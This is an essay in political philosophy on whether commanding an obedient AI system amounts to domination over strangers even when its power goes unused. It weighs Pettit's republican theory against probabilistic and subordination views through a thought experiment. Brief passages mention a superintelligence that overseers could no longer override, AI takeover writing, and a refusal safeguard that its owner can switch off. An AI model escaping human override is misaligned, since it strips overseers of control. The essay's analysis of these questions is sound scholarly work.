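# Whether controlling an obedient AI system is domination even if its power is never used

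## Domination as unchecked power, and the case of an obedient AI

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is a family of views about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. Its central idea is that people are free when they have no master, and its vocabulary comes from slavery. The Romans called a slave's master a *dominus* and the slave's dependence on the master's will *dominatio*. Towards the end of the twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the idea, which Pettit named freedom as non-domination. People have this freedom when they are securely protected against anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. People who live under such a power are dominated, whether or not its holder ever uses it.

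The republican claim about unused power bears on artificial intelligence. Someone who alone commands a capable and fully obedient AI system might be able to interfere with a great many people, most of them strangers, and might never do it. If republicans are right, those people may still be unfree despite the commander's restraint.

### The kind master

Republicans usually begin with a slave whose master is kind. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives, the master has a legal right to whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and certainly freer than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave would also become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and pleasing him. Republicans grant that this skill makes him better off but deny that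 it makes him any freer, because he still does everything by permission. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

The same encyclopedia entry gives a second example, which is closer to the case of one power over many strangers. Britain governed its American colonies lightly, yet Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the colonists lived in servitude, because the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

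Isaiah Berlin popularized the rival view, freedom as non-interference. Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors; Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees that the doors must be open and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will. The two views also disagree about interference that the affected person controls. Suppose a drinker gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. A friend who refuses an early request is interfering, but on the drinker's own terms, so republicans see no domination in it. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, ranks domination without interference as worse for freedom than interference without domination.

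If interference were the only problem, making the master a better person would help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the republican remedy is instead to reduce his unchecked power.

### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Under Pettit's first definition of domination, from 1996, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other could make. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, still uses this version to criticize social media algorithms and the companies that build them. In 1997 Pettit changed "with impunity and at will" to "on an arbitrary basis" and kept the rest. Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes the 1997 wording, then argues that a bare capacity to interfere is too broad to capture domination as it exists in society.

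In 2002, Pettit called power "arbitrary" when nothing forces its holder to follow the interests that the other person avows or would readily avow. But "arbitrary" suggests randomness, and a master with regular habits can hold this kind of power and still be perfectly predictable. The word can also suggest that the power is unjust. By 2012 Pettit preferred "uncontrolled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism treats the new word as clearer but not as a change of view, and its entry *Domination* (2018) adds that the word made it plainer that the definition contains no moral judgement.

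In a footnote, Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is a power that nobody checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which is a power to interfere in unjustified ways. Only the first matters for domination. To establish that someone has an unchecked power, one looks at what they could do and what would stop them, whereas establishing that their interference would be unjustified requires a moral judgement. If a ruler with no court or parliament above him only ever acts to prevent murders, each of his interventions may be justified, but his power is still arbitrary in Pettit's sense. Writers on AI do not always separate the two ideas. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether people could legitimately hand authority to a superintelligent system, combines them when it describes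 Pettit's test as one of "uncontrolled capacity" for arbitrary interference.

The most exact statement of the republican view comes from Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. A person A is free in a choice, they write, to the extent that no B "has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. A and B can be individuals or suitably organised groups. Nearly every word in the formula carries some weight:

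- "To the extent" makes freedom a matter of degree.
- "No B" means that domination needs a dominator. Floods and illnesses limit what people can do, but they have no will for anyone to depend on.
- "Ability" puts the loss of freedom in what B can do, so that A may lose freedom on a day when B does nothing.
- "Uncontrolled" means that A lacks protection that would hold up if A's wishes changed or, more importantly, if B's did.

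So kindness does not make B's power controlled. It makes interference unlikely but leaves B just as able to interfere. Pettit says the same of conscience. In a passage quoted in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), which attacks the theory, he observes that someone who thinks interference wrong may still come to practise it, out of weakness or malice, and concludes that only external checks can contain domination. Power is therefore uncontrolled when its holder can use it or not at will, with no effective outside check. Republicans disagree about whether A must hold that check or whether well-designed laws are enough. This disagreement starts to matter once the powerful person has overseers.

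### Interference and the basic liberties

For Pettit, interfering with someone's choice means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The encyclopedia's entry on domination uses the example of a bicycle. Crushing it under a car removes the option of riding it, knifing the tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair, and telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. An offer that the person can turn down is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Accidents do not count either. Hamilton's example is a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes another traveller's favourite seat some stops before that traveller gets on.

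The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, which a society should secure equally for everyone. Lovett and Pettit's list includes speech, association, residence, employment, ownership and exchange. A choice qualifies if it is important for living well in that society and if everyone can exercise it at the same time without preventing others from doing so. The list can change with technology and culture. Focusing on basic liberties keeps the theory from treating every petty power as a grave wrong. A stranger who could take the last seat in a café has some power over the next customer's choices, but choosing where to sit in a café is not a basic liberty.

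Pettit's rule of thumb for how much protection freedom requires is the "eyeball test". People have enough security when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This doesn't require perfect protection, which nobody could provide. The test is about reasons, and a timid person may feel fear without having a reason for it. People can also have reason to fear without feeling it. An employee might speak freely at election time because the boss, who could fire anyone for speaking out, has decided to be indulgent this year. The employee may feel no fear, but in Pettit's view has latitude and not liberty.

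### Vera and Tomas

A principal is the person or body whose instructions an AI system carries out. An obedient AI does whatever its principal instructs, as far as it is able, and never refuses or pursues aims of its own. The definition is deliberately extreme, to set aside the worry, common in writing about the dangers of AI, that systems will escape human control. The remaining concern is the human who gives the orders.

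Suppose Vera heads a company and alone commands an AI system that carries out every instruction she gives. It could close a person's accounts, break into their devices or have drones follow them around the city, but she never orders any of this. Tomas is a journalist in the same city who has never met her.

The system could interfere with Tomas in every way on Pettit's list. Closing his accounts would remove options, since he could no longer pay his rent or buy a train ticket. Drones overhead would attach a penalty to meeting a source without preventing it, because sources who want to stay anonymous would soon refuse to come. With access to his phone, the system could alter the messages he reads or find something Vera might use to threaten him. It could therefore interfere with his speech, association, ownership and residence, and his work depends on at least the first two.

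Tomas's ignorance of this makes no difference, because Pettit holds that a person can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns afterwards that another had power over their basic liberties will recognise that they were not fully free at the time. Vera knows what her system can do, so she meets Pettit's further condition that the dominator be aware of their power. He holds that an agent unaware of having the means to interfere has no real power to do so.

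The case that Vera dominates Tomas, and many others besides, runs as follows:

1. An uncontrolled power to interfere in someone's basic liberties is domination, even if its holder never uses it.
2. Whoever commands a capable, obedient AI system holds a power to interfere in the basic liberties of everyone the system can reach.
3. In Vera's case that power is hers, and does not belong to the machine or to its maker.
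4. Nothing outside Vera's own will controls the power.

Therefore Vera dominates everyone within the system's reach.

None of the premises concerns Vera's character or the chance that she will one day turn on somebody. If the premises are true, the conclusion holds however scrupulous she is. The conclusion also implies that she may dominate everyone her system can reach, without legal title to any of them. A slaveholder's power, by contrast, came from laws and customs that many other people upheld, and it covered only the people he held as slaves.

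Premise 1 depends on the definition of domination, particularly the claim that a power can take away freedom even if no one uses it. The main support for this claim is the example of the kind master, because anyone who agrees that his slave is unfree accepts that the claim is true in at least one case. That does not make Tomas's position the same as the slave's, and some critics think that a power takes away little or no freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it.

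Premise 2 is about the ability to interfere, and Vera must have that ability now. It isn't enough that she might acquire it. The premise also relies heavily on the AI being obedient. A general can also have people followed, but only if soldiers carry out the order.

Premise 3 depends on who B is in Lovett and Pettit's formula, and writers on AI have answered that differently. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* holds that a superintelligent system would itself have the dominating power, because its overseers could no longer override it in practice, whatever the rules were. By contrast, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. They allow, though, that a bank's lending algorithm might pass on the will of the people who made it. An obedient AI is clearly closer to the bank's algorithm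 than to the superintelligent system. But its maker and its commander may be different people, and under premise 3 the commander holds the power.

Premise 4 depends on the notion of uncontrolled power, and it is a strong claim about anyone who lives under a legal system. Breaking into a journalist's phone is a crime in many countries, so the premise has to mean that in practice nobody, including the police and the courts, would prevent Vera from giving the order or hold her accountable for it. If some outside body could reliably do either, the premise would be false, or at least less true. Vera's own good intentions would not make it less true. Even if she sincerely and publicly promised never to use the system against journalists, keeping the promise would still be up to her.

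## Whether power that is never used takes away freedom

Vera's system has so far changed nothing in Tomas's life. His accounts are open, he meets whom he likes and no drone has ever followed him. Under Premise 1, he is still less than free, because all of this depends on Vera leaving him alone. Liberal critics of republicanism agree that power like hers can reduce people's freedom, but deny that it does so just by existing. They think Tomas loses freedom in proportion to the chance that Vera will interfere, so he loses almost none if that chance is negligible.

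### Acting by someone's leave

Pettit thinks a choice changes when it depends on someone else's willingness to let it happen. Suppose a weaker person can do either of two things, but only while a stronger person stays friendly. *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) discusses a passage in which Pettit holds that each option has then become a different one, which is to do that thing provided the stronger person stays friendly. For example, Tomas can publish a story about the city's housing contracts, provided Vera doesn't mind. She has never minded anything he wrote, and he doesn't know about the condition, but on Pettit's account it still exists.

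In 2011 Pettit built a further argument on a point that Isaiah Berlin had accepted. Thomas Hobbes had held that a locked tennis court makes people unfree to play only if they want to play. Berlin saw that on this view a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave, so he required every door to be open, even those a person has no wish to go through. Pettit agrees, but points out that on Berlin's view the prisoner could still free himself by charming the guard, much as the slave could by pleasing his master. He calls this "liberation by ingratiation" and finds it as absurd as liberation by wanting less, since in both cases the person has only adapted to an obstacle that is still there. He concludes that Berlin's position is unstable, and that anyone who accepts Berlin's reasoning should also accept that freedom requires non-domination.

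Suppose that Tomas found out about the system, dropped an investigation into Vera's company and started writing admiring profiles of her. She would be less likely to ever move against him, but it would be odd to say that this made him freer.

### Freedom as a matter of probability

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit's argument works only against a crude version of the liberal view. They defend a view they call pure negative freedom, on which a person is unfree to do something only if someone else prevents them from doing it, or would if they tried. Hillel Steiner, who holds the same view, gives the example of a room with an open door that someone will lock as soon as you head for it. On this view, you are already unfree to leave, even if you never get up.

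They also distinguish particular freedoms from overall freedom, which depends on how many combinations of actions a person could carry out without someone stopping them, and with what probability. A threat reduces overall freedom by removing some of these combinations. If Vera would close Tomas's accounts after he published a certain story, he is free to publish it and free to pay next month's rent, but he can't do both. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) borrow Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines. Each choice may lead to a main line with many further branches or only to a siding. A powerful person can remove many of someone's later options without interfering with what they are doing today.

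This gives Carter and Kramer an answer about ingratiation. Kramer imagines a bully, Barry, who won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled for some time. Ernest can't eat the apple now, but he was free all along to eat it later by grovelling first. Moen compares him to someone who has to work and save before buying a house, and who doesn't become free to buy it by saving. Barry has taken away the combinations of actions in which Ernest eats the apple and keeps his self-respect, and grovelling doesn't bring those back. By the same reasoning, Tomas gains no freedom by writing admiring profiles. If he needed to write them to be safe, Vera had already removed every course of action in which he exposes her company and keeps his bank account.

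Pettit has replied that counting combinations may soften the difficulty but does not remove it. Moen thinks it does, and counting combinations does seem to answer the charge about ingratiation. But that answer works only if the stronger party would punish something. If Vera would punish nothing, Carter and Kramer have no lost combinations to count, and they must say that her power takes away none of Tomas's freedom.

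### The gentle giant

Kramer accepts that consequence and defends it with an example. A giant lives near a village and is strong enough to rule it as a tyrant. But he hates company and wants only to be left alone in his cave, so the probability of his interfering with anyone is, in Kramer's words, "effectively zero". The villagers know this and live without fear of him. Kramer grants that the giant meets Pettit's criteria for a dominator, but takes the case to show that someone can meet them without significantly reducing anyone's freedom.

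Quentin Skinner reaches the opposite conclusion: if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity, the community is "wholly enslaved". Pettit's view implies much the same, because the giant's temperament makes interference unlikely but leaves him able to interfere. A person can also dominate others without wanting to. "Whether I like it or not", Pettit writes of himself as the dominator, "you are dependent and I exercise domination".

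The giant resembles Vera more closely than the kind master does. A slave with a kind master still can't vote, stand for office or make a contract without permission, and the courts will enforce these limits. Fabian Wendt, whom Moen discusses, thinks the real wrong of slavery is that one person owns another. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, goes further and denies that any slave escapes interference. He argues that a prison wall interferes even with a prisoner who sits still, because it limits what he can do. In the same way, laws limit people who never break them, and enslavement limits a slave whose owner is kind.

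If Wendt or Goldwater is right, someone can agree that the kind master's slave is unfree without thinking that unused power makes him unfree. Tomas has all his legal rights, and no court would return him to Vera if he moved away. On Goldwater's account, Vera's system would seem to be like a prison wall only if Tomas could do something that would set it off. So the slave example supports premise 1 less in Tomas's case than it first appears to, and readers who feel sure about the slave may feel much less sure about the village.

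Moen also finds a problem within Pettit's own theory. The villagers seem to pass the eyeball test, since they have no good reason to fear the giant or defer to him. Laws and guards to restrain him would take their time and money without letting them do anything they can't already do, so they could reasonably vote against such measures. If passing the eyeball test is enough for freedom, Pettit should therefore agree with Kramer that the villagers are free.

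In his 2026 paper, Pettit writes that people under such a power have every reason to worry about it, even if they think its holder is unlikely to turn hostile, though they will worry more the more likely this is. This is hard to believe of the villagers if worrying means expecting harm, and easier to believe if it means objecting to their position. But if it means objecting, the eyeball test no longer supports the verdict on the giant, and that verdict rests only on the definition of domination.

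Carter holds that outside such stories the two theories never disagree in a way that matters, because they imply equivalent judgments about how free people are and how to make them freer. Moen accepts this for Pettit's theory as it stands. Reliable laws against violence, fraud and spying enable people to pass the eyeball test, and also increase the number of things people can do without someone stopping them.

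Moen (2023) argues in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that republicans can get a distinctive result only by demanding so much protection that it closes off more courses of action than it secures. Citizens would have to look for abuses of power, whereas Pettit asks them only to object to those they notice. A state that encouraged everyone to live like this would favour one idea of the good life over others, and Pettit wants the state to be neutral between them. Restraining Vera need not close off more than it secures. The villagers gain nothing from the money they spend because they are certain of the giant's character, but nobody in Tomas's city knows Vera's that well.

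### Fear, likelihood and mere possibility

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson reach a view close to Carter and Kramer's. In *Freedom from Fear*, which Goldwater quotes at length, they imagine a couple who want to paint their house white in a city that forbids it. The couple lose their freedom long before any constable comes to arrest them, because the threat is already real. But it seems premature to be afraid whenever there is any chance of a constable coming, and a sensible person would first find out how large the chance is. Goodin and Jackson therefore reject both "actualism" and "possibilism" and define freedom as the absence of probable obstacles to action. On their account, Tomas should fear Vera's system exactly as much as anything else that is equally likely to do him the same harm.

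Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the mere possibility of interference took away freedom, nobody would be free. They mainly target a relative of republicanism developed by Christian List and Laura Valentini, which requires secure protection from all interference, including interference that laws control. Suppose Mark naps at home while his wife has a kitchen knife within reach. She could easily kill him if she chose to. If that possibility is enough to make a slave unfree, then Mark is unfree too, along with everyone who eats in a restaurant or waits on a railway platform. Mark would also have no freedom left to lose, so he would be no freer than a man whose wife is about to stab him.

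Republicans can reply that Mark's wife couldn't do it with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman accept that this reply protects Pettit's theory from everyday cases, but they think it has an odd result, since a stabbing surely takes away the victim's freedom whether or not a court punishes the attacker. Pettit also doesn't require the police to catch everyone. Moen reports that Pettit treats an occasional unpunished crime as bad luck, not as a sign that the victim had no real protection. So premise 1 depends heavily on the word "uncontrolled". Many people in the city could hurt Tomas as badly as Vera could, but if premise 4 is true, Vera is the one who would face no consequences.

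Carter and Shnayderman give another example, which is harder to answer by pointing to impunity. They compare how the Patriot Act, an American security law that gave the executive new powers, affects Joe and Musa. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The powers cover both men, but the government is far likelier to use them on Musa. A theory can imply that Musa has lost much more freedom than Joe only if it counts how probable interference is, and not just whether it is possible. Vera's city would contain the same contrast, since her system could reach a retired baker as easily as it could reach Tomas, who might one day write about her.

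Pettit accepts that likelihood matters. He says that the chance of suffering interference is one ground for concern, and that this concern grows with the probability. It is greater for Musa than for Joe, and greater for Tomas than for the baker. But anyone who lives under another's power has a second ground for concern, the power itself, which stays the same however likely interference is. Where somebody merely might acquire such a power later, Pettit recognises only the first ground. He also accepts that domination is more intense when interference is more likely, which allows him to say that an actual attack makes matters worse. He needs to show that the second ground is distinct from the first.

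### A risk of 1 in 1,000

Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Vera will order her system to close Tomas's accounts and publish the names of his sources. If each year is independent of the others, the chance that she never does this in 50 years is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, and the chance that she does it at least once is about 4.9%.

Suppose Tomas instead lives in a second city, where there is no Vera. His bank and his phone company share an ageing computer, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault in it will lock his accounts and leak the same names online. Nobody planned the fault or can trigger it. His risk over 50 years is again 4.9%, so an insurer should charge him the same premium in either city. Does he have any complaint in the first city that he lacks in the second?

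One difference between Vera and the computer is that Vera might care what Tomas writes. Her 1 in 1,000 could be the product of a 1% chance that he comes across a story that would ruin her and a 10% chance that she would do whatever it took to keep him from publishing it. He would then face a 10% risk in the year when his freedom to publish matters most, which gives him reason to avoid such stories altogether. This is a real complaint, but Carter and Kramer can explain it. They ask how likely interference would be if Tomas attempted a particular action, so for that story they would use the 10% figure.

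He might also complain that the figure of 1 in 1,000 describes Vera only as she is now. She could become bitter, or sell the company. Her system would presumably obey whoever took over from her, whereas Kramer's giant can't leave his strength to anyone. If she left after 20 years and her successor's yearly chance of acting against Tomas was 1 in 100, his risk over the full 50 years would be about 27%. Carter and Shnayderman similarly say that a slave could be almost as free as other people only if the master was extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell the slave, or to die without having arranged for the slave's release. But a careful estimate of Tomas's risk would already include the chances that Vera changes or someone else takes over.

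Suppose the estimate includes everything, and the risk from Vera is 1 in 1,000 whatever Tomas writes and whoever owns the company. For Goodin and Jackson, the two cities are now equally frightening. Carter and Kramer still see a difference in kind, because they hold that only people can make Tomas unfree, while a faulty computer just makes him less able to do things. But they think he loses little freedom in Vera's city, because the size of the loss depends on the probability. Pettit holds that the risk gives Tomas the same reason for concern in both cities, and that Vera's power gives him a second reason in hers.

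The disagreement is clearest when both risks fall. If engineers repair the computer and Vera grows wiser, each yearly chance might drop to one in a million, or about 0.005% over 50 years. Carter and Kramer would say that both problems have almost disappeared. Pettit would say that the repair has dealt with the computer, but that Vera's new wisdom has made Tomas no freer, because she can still decide whether he keeps his accounts and sources. On Pettit's view, only a check that held whatever she came to want would help him.

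The only complaint left is therefore that it is up to her. The complaint can't be based on Tomas having someone to complain to, because in the second city he could complain to the company that failed to repair the computer. It can't be a worry about risk either, because the risks in the example are equal. Those equal risks give no further argument to someone who sees nothing wrong with depending on another person's will once the danger is gone.

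In practice the two sides would often recommend the same thing. Kramer himself says that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. Nobody can observe how likely Vera is to use her power in a given year, and she has every reason to claim that the chance is low. A city council that cared only about risk would therefore have good reason to want outside controls on her system. It would be willing to drop them if it got good enough evidence about her, whereas a republican council wouldn't.

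### Kolodny on subordination

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, gives a different account of what is wrong with having a master. Kolodny argues that people have a claim against standing in a relation of inferiority to another person, which he calls subordination. A difference in power amounts to subordination only if the stronger party exercises or endorses the power, or the weaker party submits to it. Someone endorses a power by welcoming it, exploiting it (accepting gifts from nervous people, for instance) or wanting others to look up to them because of it. Submitting includes fearing what the stronger party may do, feeling grateful for what they have refrained from doing, and acting out either feeling, sincerely or not.

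The two people also need to have a genuine relationship. The inequality is less bad, or not bad at all, if something tempers it, for example because it is brief, confined to a narrow part of life or easy to escape.

Vera and Tomas have no relationship. Vera subordinates nobody as long as she gives no orders and takes no satisfaction in her power, and nobody fears or thanks her. She may take some satisfaction in it, since she has chosen to keep the system. But Pettit presumes that the weaker party has to notice the endorsement, in which case a private feeling wouldn't count.

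On Kolodny's account, a newspaper report about the system could help to bring about the wrong. Once Tomas knew what Vera could do, he might lie awake worrying about it, or feel obliged to her for leaving him alone, and then he would be submitting. If that was enough to put them in a relationship, he would be her subordinate, and little would temper the inequality, because her power extends to most of his life and he couldn't easily escape it. For Pettit, the report would not change Tomas's position.

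Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about "some counterfactual world" in which the powerful behave badly, instead of what happens in this one. Pettit replies that a power is a feature of this world. Goldwater similarly points out that a glass is actually fragile even while it stands unbroken on a shelf. Likewise, Vera already has the power to have Tomas followed. This answers the charge that republicans worry about something unreal, but it doesn't show that Vera's power makes Tomas less free.

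Pettit's main objection is that Kolodny's ideal leaves the weaker party relying on goodwill. His example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, has enormous power over her but, according to Prospect's review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, denies her nothing. Pettit argues that if the problem is subordination, Torvald could solve it without any change in the law by being full of goodwill and perhaps regretting the power the law gives him. Nora could also solve it herself by treating him with indifference or defiance. Pettit finds it surprising that a theory should make defiance a duty of the weak and allow others to blame them for not being defiant.

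Pettit's objection doesn't quite fit Torvald. On Kolodny's conditions, Nora's fear or gratitude is enough for subordination, so Torvald's goodwill can't end it if she still feels grateful for his restraint. Changing the law might be the best way to free her of that feeling. But the objection fits Vera very well. None of Kolodny's conditions holds in her case, so Tomas can't complain of subordination, even though only her character protects him. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he thinks inferiority is more plainly objectionable.

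### What premise 1 asks of a reader

If Vera dominates Tomas, something is wrong with Tomas's position that even perfect evidence of her restraint wouldn't fix. The case of the gentle giant is the fairest test of this claim. Readers who think the villagers lack something they would have if the giant were weak, or if somebody could stop him, accept the core of the premise. Those who think the villagers lack nothing can still consider Vera's system a serious danger, but they must argue from how likely she is to use it.

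To accept the premise, the reader also has to regard what Tomas lacks as freedom. One could find something objectionable in his dependence on Vera and classify it, with Kolodny, as subjection to an alien power, without saying that it makes him any less free. The reader then has to accept that a person can lose freedom to a stranger without ever finding out. The loss needn't be large, because freedom comes in degrees on Pettit's account. The premise doesn't settle how bad such a loss is. The philosopher Morgan Luck, for one, argues that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

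## Having the power now and being able to acquire it

According to premise 2, Vera has this ability today. Almost anyone could eventually acquire an ability like it. Tomas's neighbour might take a job at his bank, and a student across the city might found a company with a system like Vera's. If the possibility of acquiring such an ability were enough for domination, everyone would dominate everyone else, and Tomas would have no particular complaint against Vera.

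### Ready to use

In 1997 Pettit defined domination as a capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis, and he required the capacity to be more or less ready to be exercised. If someone has yet to develop it, he calls this virtual or potential domination, meaning only that they might come to hold a dominating power. A locksmith with her tools in the van can open Tomas's front door tonight, but someone who has just enrolled on a locksmithing course can't, even if she will be the better locksmith in two years.

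Some writing on AI, such as Bales's *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), instead uses "potential" for a power that its holder has but does not exercise. Vera's domination of Tomas would then be potential even if the system fully worked. In Pettit's sense it would be actual, and only a power she had yet to acquire would be potential.

Requiring that a power be ready for use excludes only powers that people don't have yet, so the definition is still too broad. Swan (2003), in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, objects that treating any ability to interfere as domination is "much too strong", since everybody has that ability over the people near them. He asks whether people should have their arms tied behind their backs to secure non-domination. A stranger's fists are always ready for use, and the law saves Tomas from domination by the stranger, as in the case of Mark and the kitchen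 knife.

### Kolodny's charge of "possibilism"

Kolodny doubts that republicans can exclude even those. He calls their view "possibilism", a word that Goodin and Jackson had also used. As he describes it, another will dominates you if it can encroach on you, however firmly it is disposed to hold back. Republicans also hold that any sort of will can dominate, including a company's or a state's. Kolodny concludes that nobody could escape domination, because some people could always combine against any given person.

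Pettit replies that "possible" covers two situations. In the first, it is possible *for* an agent to interfere, because the agent could already do so if it wanted to. This is domination, even if the agent is very unlikely to want to. In the second, it is possible *that* such an agent will appear, because someone might enter Tomas's life with the power, or someone already in it might gain the resources. Domination is then only a possibility, and it should concern Tomas only as far as it is probable. A republican who objects to Vera's working system therefore needn't object in the same way to every system that somebody might build.

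Pettit also quotes a passage from Kolodny's book in which Kolodny concedes that having power over you is a matter of "more than simply what I actually ...", since it includes what I can do. So anyone who objects to power at all objects partly to something the powerful may never do.

The reply succeeds against the charge as Kolodny puts it. People distinguish all the time between having an ability and being able to acquire it. A woman who speaks Portuguese and a woman who could learn it can both, in some sense, speak Portuguese, but only the first could interpret this afternoon.

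The reply is less convincing when the agent could get the missing resource just by deciding to. Suppose Vera has no system yet but could have one within a year of ordering it. It is possible that she will come to have power over Tomas, but it also seems possible for her to close his accounts, if she is willing to spend a year doing it. Pettit has to classify this case as "possible that", because that is how he classifies a present agent's gaining the resources. The distinction alone doesn't explain why a plan whose first step takes a year isn't a slow use of a power she already has.

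The 1997 condition gives an answer, since a capacity that is a year away is not "more or less ready". The delay matters because during that year the project may fail or run out of money, and courts, rivals or journalists have time to notice and step in. If Vera can act in an afternoon, Tomas has none of these protections. The boundary of "more or less" is still vague, and republicans probably have no firm answer about a system that is three weeks from completion, but a theory on which freedom comes in degrees can allow for such cases.

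### Knowing about the power

Pettit's other condition is that the dominator be aware of the power. An agent who is unaware of it has, in Pettit's terms, only a material power of interfering. Suppose Vera buys an old firm and nobody tells her that a system is still running in its basement. She can't decide to use it against Tomas because she doesn't know it exists.

The first of Kolodny's two objections is that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, so it shouldn't satisfy republicans. Like the master's kindness, it is only a fact about the power-holder's mind. Pettit says only that he doesn't consider this relevant, but his earlier work contains a fuller reply. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit allows that a check may work by putting interference "cognitively off the menu". Simpson also reports that in 2008 Pettit accepted an internal check if it disables the agent, as a phobia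 does. Ignorance can disable an agent in this way, unlike kindness. If a kind Vera came to hate Tomas, she could act at once, but if she knew nothing of the basement, she would have nothing to use against him.

Kolodny's second objection is that the holder will probably discover her material power. Pettit grants this, but takes it to mean that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. That seems right when discovery depends on luck, such as a technician happening to mention the basement, but less so when the holder could find out whenever she liked.

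An AI system that answers questions about itself creates this situation. Suppose Vera uses hers to plan deliveries and has never wondered whether it could break into a phone. If she asked, it would tell her that it could. Read literally, Pettit's condition implies that she has no power over Tomas's phone until she asks. But only her lack of interest in the question protects him, and she would become interested as soon as she wanted to hurt him. Republicans look for protection that would last if her wishes changed, but she could then learn of her power in about a minute by asking the system.

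She might not even have to ask. The owner of an ordinary tool has to know how to use it, but Vera could tell her system to stop Tomas from publishing and leave it to find the means. So she only needs to know that she has a capable system and that it does what she says. Her ignorance protects Tomas only if it would last after she turned against him. It might, if she didn't know the system existed or was so convinced it couldn't do such things that she would never try. Otherwise, she should count as holding the power before she asks, because the reason for Pettit's condition supports that conclusion even though its wording doesn't.

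### From a warehouse of computers to a working system

Suppose Vera owns a warehouse full of computers but has no trained system. By one standard she is already powerful. Bales, following other writers on AI takeover, treats power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and gives control of computing technology as an example. But no order she could give today would affect Tomas's accounts, so she has only the potential to dominate him.

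Tomas may still be in more danger than if Vera had a finished system. If she has a 1 in 2 chance of completing one within the year, and a 1 in 50 chance of then using it against him before the year is out, his risk for the year is 1 in 100. That is ten times the 1 in 1,000 he faced from the Vera who had a working system. On Pettit's view, the Vera with the warehouse dominates nobody through AI, although Tomas has more reason to expect harm from her, which is odd only if domination is supposed to measure danger.

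Now suppose Vera has trained a system but never tested what it can do. Whether she has the material power depends on the system's abilities, which a test would reveal but not change. If the system can close Tomas's accounts, she is like someone holding a loaded gun who thinks it may be loaded. She is unsure what will happen if she pulls the trigger, but she knows how to pull it, and she therefore dominates him.

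If the system doesn't work, Vera lacks that power, but she may have another if Tomas believes that it works. Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", and a credible threat is itself a form of interference. Vera could frighten Tomas into dropping a story by threatening to use the system.

Testing would reduce Vera's uncertainty but might not end it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, with access to the model and some information from the company. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable results. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but remained uncertain. Someone in Vera's position will often be left with similar uncertainty.

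Suppose next that the system works and has a safeguard that makes it refuse any order to harm a private person, but Vera can switch the safeguard off with one command. She still dominates Tomas, almost as much as she would without it. The safeguard makes harm less likely, because it might stop an order that she gave in a temper and regretted a minute later. But it stays on only because she leaves it on. She is like a master who locks his whip in a cupboard and keeps the key in his pocket. Things would be different if she couldn't switch the safeguard off.

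The last version of the system has been tested and has no safeguard, and Vera knows what it can do. If it reliably does what she orders, she already has the ability that premise 2 attributes to her.

### How reliable the power must be

It must matter whether the door would close if Pettit's doorkeeper pushed it, even if it doesn't matter how likely he is to push it. The chance that Vera's system harms Tomas in a given year is the chance that she gives the order multiplied by the chance that the order succeeds. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2, his risk is 1 in 2,000. Someone who measures freedom by risk can use this product. Republicans set aside the first number when they ask whether Vera dominates him, but they can't set aside the second, because if it were zero she would have no ability to interfere. Their reason for treating the two differently is that the first depends on what Vera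 wants and the second doesn't.

The second number needn't be close to 1. A slaveholder whose overseer carried out only half of the floggings he ordered would still be a master. Pettit describes a power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will", and says in another context that an agent's control over an outcome must be generally reliable but need not always succeed. At the other extreme, a man who holds a lottery ticket and could ruin Tomas if he won doesn't dominate him. In between, the less reliable Vera's system is, the less she dominates Tomas.

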